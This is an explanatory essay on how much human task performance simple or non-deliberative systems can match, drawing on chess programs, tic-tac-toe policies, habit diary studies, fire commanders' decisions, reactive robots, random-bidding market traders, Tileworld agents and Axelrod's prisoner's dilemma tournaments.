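# How much human task performance can simple or non-deliberative systems achieve?

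## What does it mean for a simple or non-deliberative system to match a person?

A simple system can be fully described with a few rules, a few adjustable numbers or a little code. A non-deliberative system, when it makes a decision, goes from input to action without generating and comparing alternatives or working through intermediate steps. Researchers in psychology, robotics, statistics and computer science have found systems of both kinds doing work that seems to need intelligence. How much these systems can do bears on how much of what people do takes thought, and on how hard it would be to build a machine that does the same.

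Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, picked chess partly because people generally believed that skilful play requires thinking. He wrote that a program that played well would force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what we mean by the word. We can also look at how the system gets its result without settling what "thinking" means, and doing so shows that "simple" can mean several things.

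### Three properties that come apart

A system might be called simple or non-deliberative because it has a short description, does little computation for each decision, or acts without comparing alternatives. A thermostat has all three properties, which may be why people so easily confuse them. Most of the interesting systems have only one or two.

| System | Short description? | Little computation per decision? | No comparison of alternatives? |
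|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exhaustive chess searcher | Yes | No, impossibly much | No |
| Large network that picks a chess move in one pass | No | Only next to exhaustive search | Yes, at least openly |
| Rule-based medical program | Short reasoning part, long list of rules | Usually | Depends on the program |

The chess searcher is the clearest case of a simple method that needs an impractical amount of computation. It tries every move, every reply, and every reply to that until each line of play ends, then works backwards to choose a move. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 10³ possibilities for one move by each side and about 10¹²⁰ for a 40-move game. At one line of play per microsecond, the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

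The large network is nearly the reverse. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks with up to 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far too many to count as a short description. One version takes in a position and outputs a move. The version behind their main results runs once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, so it compares alternatives but never examines the opponent's replies. Although the models don't look ahead, the researchers call them impractically slow for computer tournaments.

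The medical program is harder to classify. It is an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists to cases in one field. Kirsh's *Foundations of artificial intelligence* (1991) describes the usual design, in which a fairly uncomplicated "inference engine", the same for every field, draws conclusions from a knowledge base as complicated as the skill requires. The knowledge base should count towards the program's length, and it can make the program long even though the engine is simple. Whether the program deliberates depends on how its rules connect. O'Reilly's *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* gives an example of a rule that goes directly from a patient's description (male, over 50, never smoked, high blood sugar) to a medication. A program made only of such rules does not deliberate, because it compares nothing. If it first infers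 a likely disease, then a likely cause, and then ranks several treatments, it deliberates a little.

### Three ways to play noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to illustrate all this. It has 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same position, and 255,168 possible games. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

Any complete way of playing a game is a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. Shannon used "strategy" for much the same thing, a process for choosing a move in any position, possibly with an element of chance. The definition doesn't specify how the mapping works inside, and there are at least three ways to build one.

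The simplest such system is a table that lists a move for every position. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described one made of matchboxes. His machine, MENACE, had 287 boxes, one for each essentially distinct position that the opening player can meet, and each box held beads whose colours stood for the open squares. To get a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determined the move. After a defeat, the operator removed the beads that had been played. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the played colour to each box used, and after a win, three. A table plays only as well as its entries allow, and when Michie simulated a similar learner on a computer against random opponents, neither of two runs reached infallible play, which he attributed to rewards and punishments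 that were too strong.

The second way is a short ordered list of rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used one in a program of 1972. The player takes the first rule that applies:

1. Complete a row of three.
2. Block the opponent's row of three.
3. Make a fork, which is a position with two winning threats at once.
4. If the opponent could make a fork next, prevent it. Where there are several possible forks, make a threat of one's own instead, provided that the opponent's forced reply does not itself create a fork.
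5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one the opponent holds.
7. Take any corner.
8. Take any side square.

The third way is search, which means explicitly looking ahead through possible actions and their consequences when making a decision. The program plays every continuation to the end and labels it a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, using the best result for itself on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's, a method called minimax.

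With the squares numbered 1 to 9 in reading order, X holds the opposite corners 1 and 9, O holds the centre, and O is to move. The table needs one look-up, which might return square 2. The first three rules do not apply, but the fourth does, because X could fork at 3 or 7. If O takes a side square such as 2, it threatens to complete a line, and X must make a harmless reply at 8. If O takes a corner, X must block at the other free corner, which gives X a fork. The rules therefore have O take a side. The search program runs through at most 720 orders of filling the six empty squares and finds that all four sides draw and both corners lose.

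All three players choose a side square here, and all three can play the whole game perfectly. If they break ties the same way, their game records will be identical, and nobody could tell which method produced the moves without timing them, looking inside the machine, or changing the game. If the rules changed so that a row of three loses, the search program would need a change only to the line that scores finished games. The table would have to be filled in again, and someone would have to work out a new list of rules. Kirsh reports a related argument from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who held that explicitly stated knowledge can serve purposes the designer never foresaw and is easier to modify than knowledge built into procedures.

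The distinction between following rules and deliberating is also a little blurred. Rule 4 involves some look-ahead, because applying it means checking the opponent's forced reply. The human opponent may also be following a list of rules. Crowley and Siegler (1993), in *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe*, found that children's play is rule based and that children add new rules one at a time.

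### Paying in advance

The easy way to fill a perfect table is to run the full search once for every position and store the answers. This is called amortisation, which means doing most of the computation in advance, in training or design, so that each later decision requires little. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, describes how Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories wanted a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, but no complete set of rules for playing it existed. He had the machine work backwards through all four million possible positions and store the results in a table.

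Human reasoning can go into the stock as well. Kirsh describes work by Stanley Rosenschein and colleagues in which a designer reasons through what a machine should do in each kind of situation and builds in only the resulting reactions. In the chess networks the advance payment was machine time, roughly 8,864 days of it for the strong search engine that labelled the training data. So a fair account of a non-deliberative system has two columns, the cost of each decision and the cost of getting to the point where decisions are cheap. (The same goes for people, whose quick judgements often rest on years of practice.)

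A learning program can do the advance work too. In the second part of *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) described machine learning as a program's changing or creating stored information so that the machine's output becomes more accurate, larger in amount, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Amortisation concerns the last two improvements, which a system can gain without giving better answers.

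For some games, a short formula can replace the whole table. One is Nim, in which players remove matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player about to move is in a losing position exactly when every column has an even number of ones. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and makes every column even. Shannon thought that chess probably has no simple and exact formula like this, and a full table for chess would need about 10⁴³ entries.

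### One pass, or written steps

A neural network of the kind that plays chess or writes text is a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using stored weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Running an input through the whole sequence once is called a forward pass. Every input goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

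A language model produces text in small pieces, using roughly one forward pass for each, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. To answer 17 × 24 directly, a model writes 408 with no reasoning before it. With a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the final answer, it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then adds the two. Writing these steps gives the model more forward passes and keeps the partial results where later passes can use them. Writing such steps counts as deliberation, whether they appear in the visible reply or in a hidden trace.

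A system that answers directly may still deliberate internally, where an outside observer can't see it. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind both their chess players and most language models, may learn to carry out iterative computation across its layers, and search consists of iterative computation. As with noughts and crosses, the output does not reveal the method, and in this case looking inside the network shows only a very large set of numbers.

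### Why "how much" has several answers

As an invented example, suppose a taxi dispatcher's job contains ten recurring tasks and a short program does eight of them as well as the dispatcher, or 80% of the tasks. If those eight take three hours of an eight-hour day, the program covers 37.5% of the working time. If the firm mainly pays for the other two, say handling breakdowns and keeping large customers, the program's share of the economic value might be 15%. It covers no whole jobs unless the firm can give one dispatcher the remaining tasks of several. The share of tasks is the least stable of these figures because it changes if someone divides one task, such as answering the phone, into six smaller ones.

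We can also compare a system with people by how well it does a single task. This requires a scale and a reference group, and the result depends on which ones we choose. The largest chess network had a rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess but 2299 against other programs there. Some tasks also have a low ceiling. A child who has learned noughts and crosses properly cannot lose, so a machine only has to play as well as that child to match the best human player.

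Average and worst-case performance can differ enormously. If a player follows the list above without rule 4 and X opens, a random opponent will rarely exploit the gap. To win by the trap with two opposite corners, X must happen to open in a corner (4 chances in 9), take the opposite corner (1 in 7), block at the right square (1 in 5) and then complete the row (1 in 3), which comes to about one game in 236. Other traps make the true rate of defeat somewhat higher. But an opponent who knows this trap wins every game he opens. The seven-rule player looks nearly perfect or hopeless depending on its opponent, just as a medical program that does well on common diseases and badly on one rare, dangerous one would look good or bad depending on its patients.

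The available kinds of evidence measure different things. Observations of everyday activity measure the share of actions or time that needs no deliberation, but seldom what that time is worth. Simulations with simple agents usually show how closely a whole population reproduces some real pattern, which is weaker than showing that any one agent matches any one person. Comparisons of formulas with experts measure average accuracy on one kind of judgement, and a formula that is more accurate on average can still fail badly on an unusual case. Trials of expert systems compare their performance with that of particular specialists on one narrow task. Intelligence tests give programs a score on that test, games give them a rating against some pool of opponents, and benchmarks give the share of questions that language models answer correctly with and without written reasoning. Mathematical results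 about what a fixed number of steps can compute mostly concern the worst case as inputs grow.

None of these measurements gives the share of economic value or of whole jobs. Estimating either requires assumptions about how tasks combine into jobs, and those assumptions can easily affect the estimate more than the measurements do.

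## How much of everyday activity needs no deliberation?

Psychologists have estimated how much of daily life is habitual by interrupting people during the day and asking them. Their estimates range from 35% to 88%, mostly because they asked different questions. None asked exactly whether people had weighed alternatives before acting, so we have to interpret the figures before we can use them here.

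### What people report when interrupted

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. They also rated how often they had done the same thing in the past month, and how often in the same place. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location. By this definition, habits made up 35% of the activities in their first study and 43% in their second.

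The two figures differ partly because the studies let students record different numbers of activities. In the first study, 70 students kept a diary for one day and named a single activity per chime. In the second, 209 students kept one for two days and could name everything they were doing at once. Wood and colleagues had expected the second method to find more habits, because people are most aware of the activity that needs their attention. A student who eats a sandwich while reading a textbook, for example, will probably write down the reading. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt reported a figure of 47% from the diaries of a community sample in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits* (2005), and Neal, Wood and Quinn put the figure for students and community members together at about 45% in *Habits a repeat performance* (2006).

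But people can do something every day in the same place and still think hard about it. Studying was among the students' most common activities, and Wood and colleagues list it, along with conversation and reading, among the activities that inherently need some deliberation. Under their definition, doing calculus problems at the same desk every evening is a habit, but tying a shoelace on an unfamiliar park bench may not be, even though it takes little thought.

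For a more direct measure, two raters compared each activity in the diaries with the thought the student had written beside it. Students were thinking about something else during 60% of habits in the first study and 51% in the second, compared with 29% and 36% of other activities. So habits do free the mind, though students often thought about their habits, and their minds often wandered during other activities. Across all activities, thoughts matched the activity in 61% of cases in the first study and 53% in the second, so students' minds were elsewhere during roughly 40% of activities.

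I would not read that 40% as the share of life that needs no deliberation, because it could be too low or too high. The raters counted a thought "about how good the bread was" as matching the activity of eating, although enjoying bread is not deliberation, so the figure may leave out some activities that need none. It may also include some that do, since a student driving home who was thinking about a maths test when the chime sounded may have compared two routes a minute earlier.

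In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked about automatic behaviour more directly. They sent 105 people in Britain and Australia six prompts a day for a week and distinguished two roles of habit that earlier studies had combined. Habit can start an action, as when someone hears the alarm and reaches for the phone without deciding to. It can also help carry out an action, as when someone consciously decides to cook but chops the onions without thinking about the knife. By the researchers' count, habit started 65% of actions and helped carry out 88%. People intended 76% of their actions.

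The 88% is less impressive than it looks because, as the online publication Silicon Canals points out, an action counts if habit helps with any part of it. A run counts even if the jogger is watching carefully for the next turn on a new route, because she still moves her legs automatically. The 65% matters more for our purposes, but it depends on turning a graded answer into a yes or a no.

McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, describe the ratings in more detail, apparently from the same 105 people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had decided on the activity "automatically" and "without thinking". The average over 3,755 responses was 4.34, barely above the neutral midpoint of 4. More than two-thirds of the variation was between different moments in the same person's week, so we should be careful about describing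 people as generally deliberate or habitual. People rated their behaviour as a little more automatic when they felt sleepier than usual, but sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation.

The phone study gave a figure of 65%, compared with 35% to 47% in the diaries, because the two methods used different criteria. The diary definition requires repetition in one place, which excludes habits people perform in many places, such as checking a phone. Participants in the phone study reported whether a choice felt automatic, which can include automatic responses that people did not learn by repetition. This makes the phone study a looser measure of habit but probably a better measure of non-deliberation. It also sampled moments rather than actions, so an hour at a desk was far more likely to be recorded than two seconds at a light switch. According to Silicon Canals, the researchers suspect that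 they undercounted the smallest habits for this reason.

All of these figures rely on people knowing why they did what they did. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* describes an online experiment on helping behaviour with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. In both, the strength of a person's habit predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, yet people explained their behaviour mainly by their inner states. If this is true in general, people underreport habit. They might also compare options too quickly to notice, and so report acting "without thinking" when they had in fact compared them. We can't tell from a phone survey which error is larger.

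### Habits as stored decisions

In the phone study, most habitual behaviours were also intended. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and intended. Silicon Canals adds that about 17% were habitual but unintended and 30% were intended but not habitual, which leaves about 7% that were neither.

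This fits the idea of amortisation. A commuter tries several spots on the platform, finds that one usually leads to a free seat, and after some weeks stands there without considering the others. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, says that a habit takes around two months of daily repetition to form, although a 2021 study found a range from 4 to 335 days. If most habits form this way, the 65% measures how much of the week people can run on earlier choices and practice, but not how much a system could handle if nobody had made those choices first.

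Deliberating about a habitual task can make people perform it worse. Rebar describes a 2017 experiment in which people with an incentive to perform well tended to abandon their habits and pay closer attention to what they were doing. Those who chose to deliberate performed worse than those who acted habitually.

### Decisions at a fire

In the student diaries, the activities most likely to count as habits were washing, dressing, sleeping and waking, and mistakes in these rarely have serious consequences. People may deliberate more when a mistake could kill someone. Gary Klein is a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions at work. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, he, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about unusual incidents that demanded expertise, and examined 156 points at which a commander had made a decision.

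Klein and colleagues found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points (at most 18). At more than 80% (at least 125), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew from experience how people usually respond to it. They called this recognition-primed decision making. Recognising the type of fire brings a plan to mind, so the commander doesn't ask which of several plans is best.

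The 80% is the share of decisions that commanders made without comparing options, but an unknown part of that share still involved deliberation. In the fuller version of Klein's model, a commander with a few seconds to spare imagines carrying out his plan. If it seems likely to work, he acts on it. If he can see it going wrong, he adjusts it or goes on to the next plan that occurs to him. He doesn't compare plans side by side, but imagining a plan step by step still counts as deliberation.

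The figures also come from interviews after the event, and a commander may have considered and dropped a second option in half a second and not remember it. The percentages describe how commanders decided and don't show whether they decided well.

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein agreed in a 2009 paper on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those regularities through long practice with good feedback. A fire commander can meet both conditions, because burning buildings behave in regular ways and the commander soon finds out whether the floor held. People who pick shares or forecast political events decades ahead have much less to learn from, however long they have been doing it. They may feel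 just as sure, so Kahneman and Klein didn't accept confidence as evidence of skill.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

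The same two conditions apply to machines that learn. Donald Michie's matchbox machine for noughts and crosses met both almost perfectly, because the rules never changed and every game ended with a clear result. If either condition fails, practice will still produce quick, automatic responses, but there's no reason to expect them to be good.

### Robots without a plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view of daily life while trying to build mobile robots. He wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) that most of what people do from day to day is routine activity in a fairly benign but changing world, rather than problem-solving or planning. If he was right, robot builders should have started with routine activity.

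The robots he had in mind were Shakey at SRI in California, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, planned a route through the model and then tried to follow it. They were painfully slow, even though they had the most powerful computers available at the time and people had at least partly arranged the surroundings to suit them. Most of the time went on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning. The robots also had serious trouble when their surroundings changed. For example, the Cart lost track of its own position when the sun moved the shadows.

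Brooks left out the model and the planner. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) illustrates this design with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and lives among slow but wily predators. The insect has separate modules for feeding, wandering, running away and stopping before a collision. Each module is a finite state machine, a device that switches between a few internal states according to its input. Each reads only perhaps 10 or 20 bits from the senses, and all the modules run at the same time.

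The modules will often call for different movements, and the wiring settles these conflicts. A message from one module can override the normal input of another or suppress its output. When something looms up in front of the robot insect, the signal from the stopping module overrides all others going to the legs. When the object has gone, the signal ends and the insect goes back to wandering or feeding. Nothing inside the insect compares feeding with fleeing, because the designer made that comparison when deciding which signals should take priority, although an observer might think the insect was choosing between goals. The builder can get the lowest modules working reliably and then add more complex ones on top, which is why people describe these robots as having layers.

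The design depends on finding cues that are easy to detect. If a top right corner opposite a bottom left corner always means a door in a robot's building, the robot can find doors without being able to recognise doors in general. Kirsh notes that this works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. The robot needs very little computation for each decision because someone has studied the building first.

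By the time Kirsh was writing, robots of this sort could wander, avoid obstacles and follow corridors. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory in the late 1980s, collected empty drink cans from offices. These are respectable abilities for such simple machines, and by Brooks's account the robots coped with moving, changing surroundings that earlier robots never managed. But these abilities cover only a small part of what a person who works in an office does in a day.

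### The 97% claim

Kirsh interprets the challenge from Brooks and his fellow robot builders as the claim that 97% of human activity is "concept-free", driven by control mechanisms that we share with apes and even insects. The figure is more than a decade older than the diary studies, and we shouldn't treat it as a measurement. The claim is also much stronger than the one in the diary studies, because people can use concepts without deliberating.

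Kirsh says that having a concept means being able to pick out something that several objects share and consider whether it might also be true of others. Someone with the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can imagine a red version of something that is now blue. People can use concepts without deliberating. When you greet a colleague by name on the stairs, you don't weigh alternatives, but you do need to know that this is the same person you saw yesterday from a different angle and in a different coat. So the habit figures would not support the 97% claim even if they were all exactly right.

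Kirsh accepts that simple control can produce "a startling amount of intelligent activity", and he uses jigsaw puzzles to show how far it might go. A person doing a jigsaw looks at the gap, looks for a piece with the right sort of corner, and tries it. If five pieces look plausible, trying one shows which feature matters. The player needs a trained eye but doesn't need to plan, because a correctly placed piece never makes a later piece harder to place. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a move into an empty corner can look sensible but lose the game two turns later.

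He calls behaviour of the jigsaw kind situation-determined. What the creature can perceive now, from where it is, is enough to fix a good next action. The condition is demanding, and Kirsh lists five sorts of activity that are likely to fail it:

1. Dealing with other agents, because we often have to predict what they will do.
2. Responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as taking precautions against a future danger.
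3. Seeing a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a new recipe, taking advice or adapting a method from another setting.
4. Solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel needs, or how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot.
5. Creative activity that nothing in the surroundings prompts, which includes much of our use of language, musical performance, mime and amusing oneself.

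These are ordinary parts of the day, and a single activity can contain several. Kirsh's example is making tea for guests. The host has to work out how many people are coming and whether there is enough water, tea, cups, saucers and biscuits. Once everything is laid out, simple control can take over the pouring and stirring. Then the host has to load the tray, and where a plate should go depends on how many things are still to come, how well they stack, and whether the pile will stay up on the walk to the parlour. The host can't settle this just by looking when putting down the first plate.

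He makes the same point about driving home. He says he is often on autopilot, but at some junctions he has to choose between a boulevard and the highway, and he does so by thinking about what each would be like. Most of the drive is reactive, but he still needs a few moments of thought to take the route he prefers.

The percentage of tea-making that is free of concepts depends on what we count, as with the taxi dispatcher's job. Suppose, as an invented example, that making tea takes 60 small movements and three moments of thought (about the number of guests, the biscuits and the tray). Simple control then handles 60 of the 63 items, or about 95%, but never completes the whole activity. A figure such as 97% means little until we know what the items are.

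The parts of an activity also depend on one another. A machine that could do only the 60 movements wouldn't produce 95% of a tea party. It might bring four cups for seven people, or drop the tray in the hall. Similarly, a person in the habit studies who acts automatically for two-thirds of the week may depend on what they worked out during the other third.

Kirsh partly provides a good reply on Brooks's behalf. He says that when an activity depends on distant or future things, a creature must be able to remember, reason or ask for advice, or else it must be "pre-tuned to the future". Pre-tuning is another case of amortisation. A household that always has four people at four o'clock can have a fixed routine with four cups, so the tea-maker no longer needs to count. Kirsh's list therefore shows where someone must have prepared for the situation in advance, not that deliberation is necessary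 each time. This preparation gets harder as the number of possible situations grows. Kirsh argues that a finite state machine might cope if the future follows from the present in a simple way, but he thinks it will be unreliable when the same present could lead to several futures that call for different actions.

### Fast does not mean simple

Brooks also argues, as Kirsh reads him, that looking things up in an organised memory and reasoning about them takes too long for most real-world actions. Kirsh replies that nobody can settle this without knowing how long such look-ups take, and he gives an example in which they must be very quick. A person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds. The choice depends on what the words mean, what the speaker wants to say and what has already been said, so it surely involves concepts, although Kirsh admits that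 how people do this is a complete mystery.

This makes the interruption studies harder to interpret. If a phone buzzed in the middle of a conversation, most people would say they had been choosing their words automatically. They would be right about how it felt, but that doesn't mean a few rules could do the same job. A fluent translator likewise isn't aware of matching words between languages, yet we could hardly explain what she does without mentioning her knowledge of both. Reports of acting without thinking are evidence about awareness and, to some extent, effort, but they provide very little evidence about how large or complicated the system behind the action has to be.

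### Robots that learned their reactions

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Like Brooks's wiring, this network is a policy, but it has billions of parameters and learns its cues instead of having them designed by hand. It learns them from recordings of people operating robots, usually after earlier training on pictures and text from the internet.

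Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, described one such model, π0.5, in April 2025. The model had learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, along with a great deal of data from other robots and the web. The company tested it in homes that were new to it, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom. It often succeeded, and these jobs are well beyond wandering and following corridors. But it had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and while putting things away it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times, the kind of loop that Kirsh expected from creatures that act only on what is in front of them.

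In normal use, π0.5 does a small amount of planning. It first writes the next step as a short phrase, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for that step. To test how much this helped, the researchers had the robot skip the phrase and go straight from the instruction to movement. The full version did best, followed by a version that skipped the phrase but had still been trained on examples of breaking a job into steps. Much of the benefit of planning apparently came from this training, so the robot could do without most of the planning when it acted.

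Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025 and reported that the robot got further through multi-step tasks when it wrote out its reasoning between movements. Both companies tested their own systems on tasks they had chosen, so I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

Brooks thought that early attempts to put a reasoning system on top of a reactive one gained a little performance but only postponed the point at which the reasoning part would reach its limits. Later results partly support him, since a robot can tidy a kitchen with very little reasoning at the moment of action. They also support Kirsh, because reasoning helped on jobs with several steps, and tidying a kitchen has much in common with loading a tea tray.

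## What do simulated agents achieve with very simple rules?

Brooks's robots needed little machinery because their designers had studied the buildings first. Herbert Simon made a similar but more general claim in *The Psychology of Thinking*, using the example of an ant on a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and leaves a crooked track that would be hard to describe. Simon argued that the track's complexity comes from the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Another small creature with the same home might well leave a similar track.

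He then replaced "ant" with "man", proposing that a thinking person is also quite simple and that most of the apparent complexity of people's behavior over time comes from their surroundings. He meant this as an empirical hypothesis. We can test it by giving a model a few simple properties and seeing whether it behaves like what it models in the same or similar surroundings.

But Simon treated a person's memories as part of the surroundings, including everything a doctor has learned about diseases. If we count stored knowledge as part of the person, as we counted the rules as part of the expert system, a person isn't a simple system even if Simon is otherwise right.

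Simulations are a good place to test the idea, because researchers can change the ant and the beach separately.

### Traders who bid at random

In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. People who trade this way in laboratory experiments usually obtain nearly all the available gains. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder replaced the people with programs that chose prices at random. A buyer could bid anything from zero up to what the item was worth to it, and a seller could ask anything from its cost up to a fixed limit. These markets still obtained close to 100% of the available gains, much like markets of people.

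Efficiency here means the traders' total gain divided by the largest possible total gain. Suppose three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £4, three sellers have costs of £2, £5 and £7, and each can trade once. The best outcome is for the first two buyers to buy from the first two sellers. The buyers get items worth £18 to them and the sellers give up items that cost them £7, so the total gain is £11. The prices don't affect this total, because an extra pound for a seller is a pound less for a buyer.

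If these traders ignored their budgets and continued until everyone had traded, the total gain would be £22 minus £14, which is £8, or 73% of the maximum. With budgets, the £4 buyer can deal only with the £2 seller, and trading can end with a total gain of £11, £9 or £8. We can simulate random bidding by repeatedly picking one buyer and one seller, having each draw a random price (with £10 as the highest ask), and recording a deal whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. Trading then reaches the £11 maximum about 61% of the time, and average efficiency is about 91%.

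The budget rule works by making valuable deals more likely than poor ones. The £10 buyer and the £2 seller agree in 40% of their meetings, but the £8 buyer and the £7 seller agree in only 2%. A real double auction adds competition, because a seller also has to undercut the lowest current ask. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* compares several procedures in which random traders trade one after another, and finds that the double auction is the most efficient.

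I think "zero intelligence" slightly understates these traders' abilities. They never pay more for an item than it is worth to them, which is good sense. Gode and Sunder treated this limit as a discipline that the market imposes, but in most real markets a buyer with enough money can overpay.

Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, disputed the further claim that the traders' prices settle near the theoretical equilibrium, the price at which buyers want exactly as many items as sellers offer. They showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price can be well away from equilibrium, by an amount predictable from probability alone. For example, suppose five buyers each value an item at £10 and ten sellers each have a cost of £2. Only half the sellers can make a sale, so competition should push the price down to about £2. But if the traders follow the simple procedure above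 and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is £6. Efficiency is still 100%, because every possible deal gains £8.

Cliff and Bruten then gave their traders a simple way of adapting. These "zero-intelligence-plus" traders did better than random ones, and Cliff later found that they could beat people in some auctions. That is stronger evidence about individual ability than the original result, which describes only the market as a whole. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning (improvement by trial and error) to search for better strategies against zero-intelligence traders and found profitable ones. This suggests that a trader who bids at random may earn less than he could, even if the market stays efficient.

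Random traders can still explain some odd features of human markets. In theory, a price ceiling set above the equilibrium price should make no difference, but in laboratory markets it does. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) found that random traders account for many, though not all, of the ceiling's effects.

### When is it worth thinking again?

Random bidding takes almost no time, but planning takes longer, and the situation may change before the plan is ready. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld to study this problem and described it in 1990. An agent moves around a grid, putting tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate set by the experimenter. If the agent spends too long planning how to reach a hole, the hole may disappear before the agent gets there.

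In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before thinking again, with cautious ones, which reconsider often. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. When planning took little time, cautious agents did better, especially in a fast-changing world, because they could drop a plan once its target hole had vanished. Bold agents did better when planning took longer.

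In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld. Agents now had to refuel and build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and they earned more for matching a tile's shape to a hole, so they had more to deliberate about. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed stopped to think whenever it noticed a change.

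The most committed agent scored higher at every speed, though the difference was "not enormous" and was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest world, there was usually enough time to think about everything. As the world sped up, thinking took up more of the available time and commitment helped more. Beyond a certain speed, commitment helped less, because an agent that sticks to its plan misses new opportunities, and these matter more when it can complete only a few tasks. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly.

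All of these agents plan, so the experiments test how often an agent should deliberate and don't show that it could do without deliberation. The best amount of deliberation also depends on the planner's speed, so a rule such as "don't reconsider" may work very well on a slow computer but poorly on a fast one in the same world.

### Tit-for-tat

In Tileworld, holes appear and disappear regardless of what the agent does, but in a game the agent faces another player who responds to it. One such game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting in a single round, but over many rounds players can reward or punish each other for past moves.

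Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. There were 14 entries in the first tournament and 63 in the second. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. In the surviving code from the second tournament, a single instruction implements this rule.

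Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single game, because it never defects first. Over 151 rounds, the average length in the second tournament, it loses to a program that always defects by 150 points to 155. But two tit-for-tat programs earn 453 points each when they meet, while two constant defectors earn 151 each. If two tit-for-tat programs and two constant defectors each play the other three once, the tit-for-tat programs finish with 753 points apiece and the defectors with 461. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success partly to its readiness to cooperate again after an opponent defected, and to its simplicity, which made its strategy easy for opponents to recognize.

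Luck also played some part in tit-for-tat's win. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it tries to end cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 turns whether the opponent seems random or persistently uncooperative. It averaged 2.861 points per turn, against 2.878 for tit-for-tat, so the extra rules made very little difference against these opponents.

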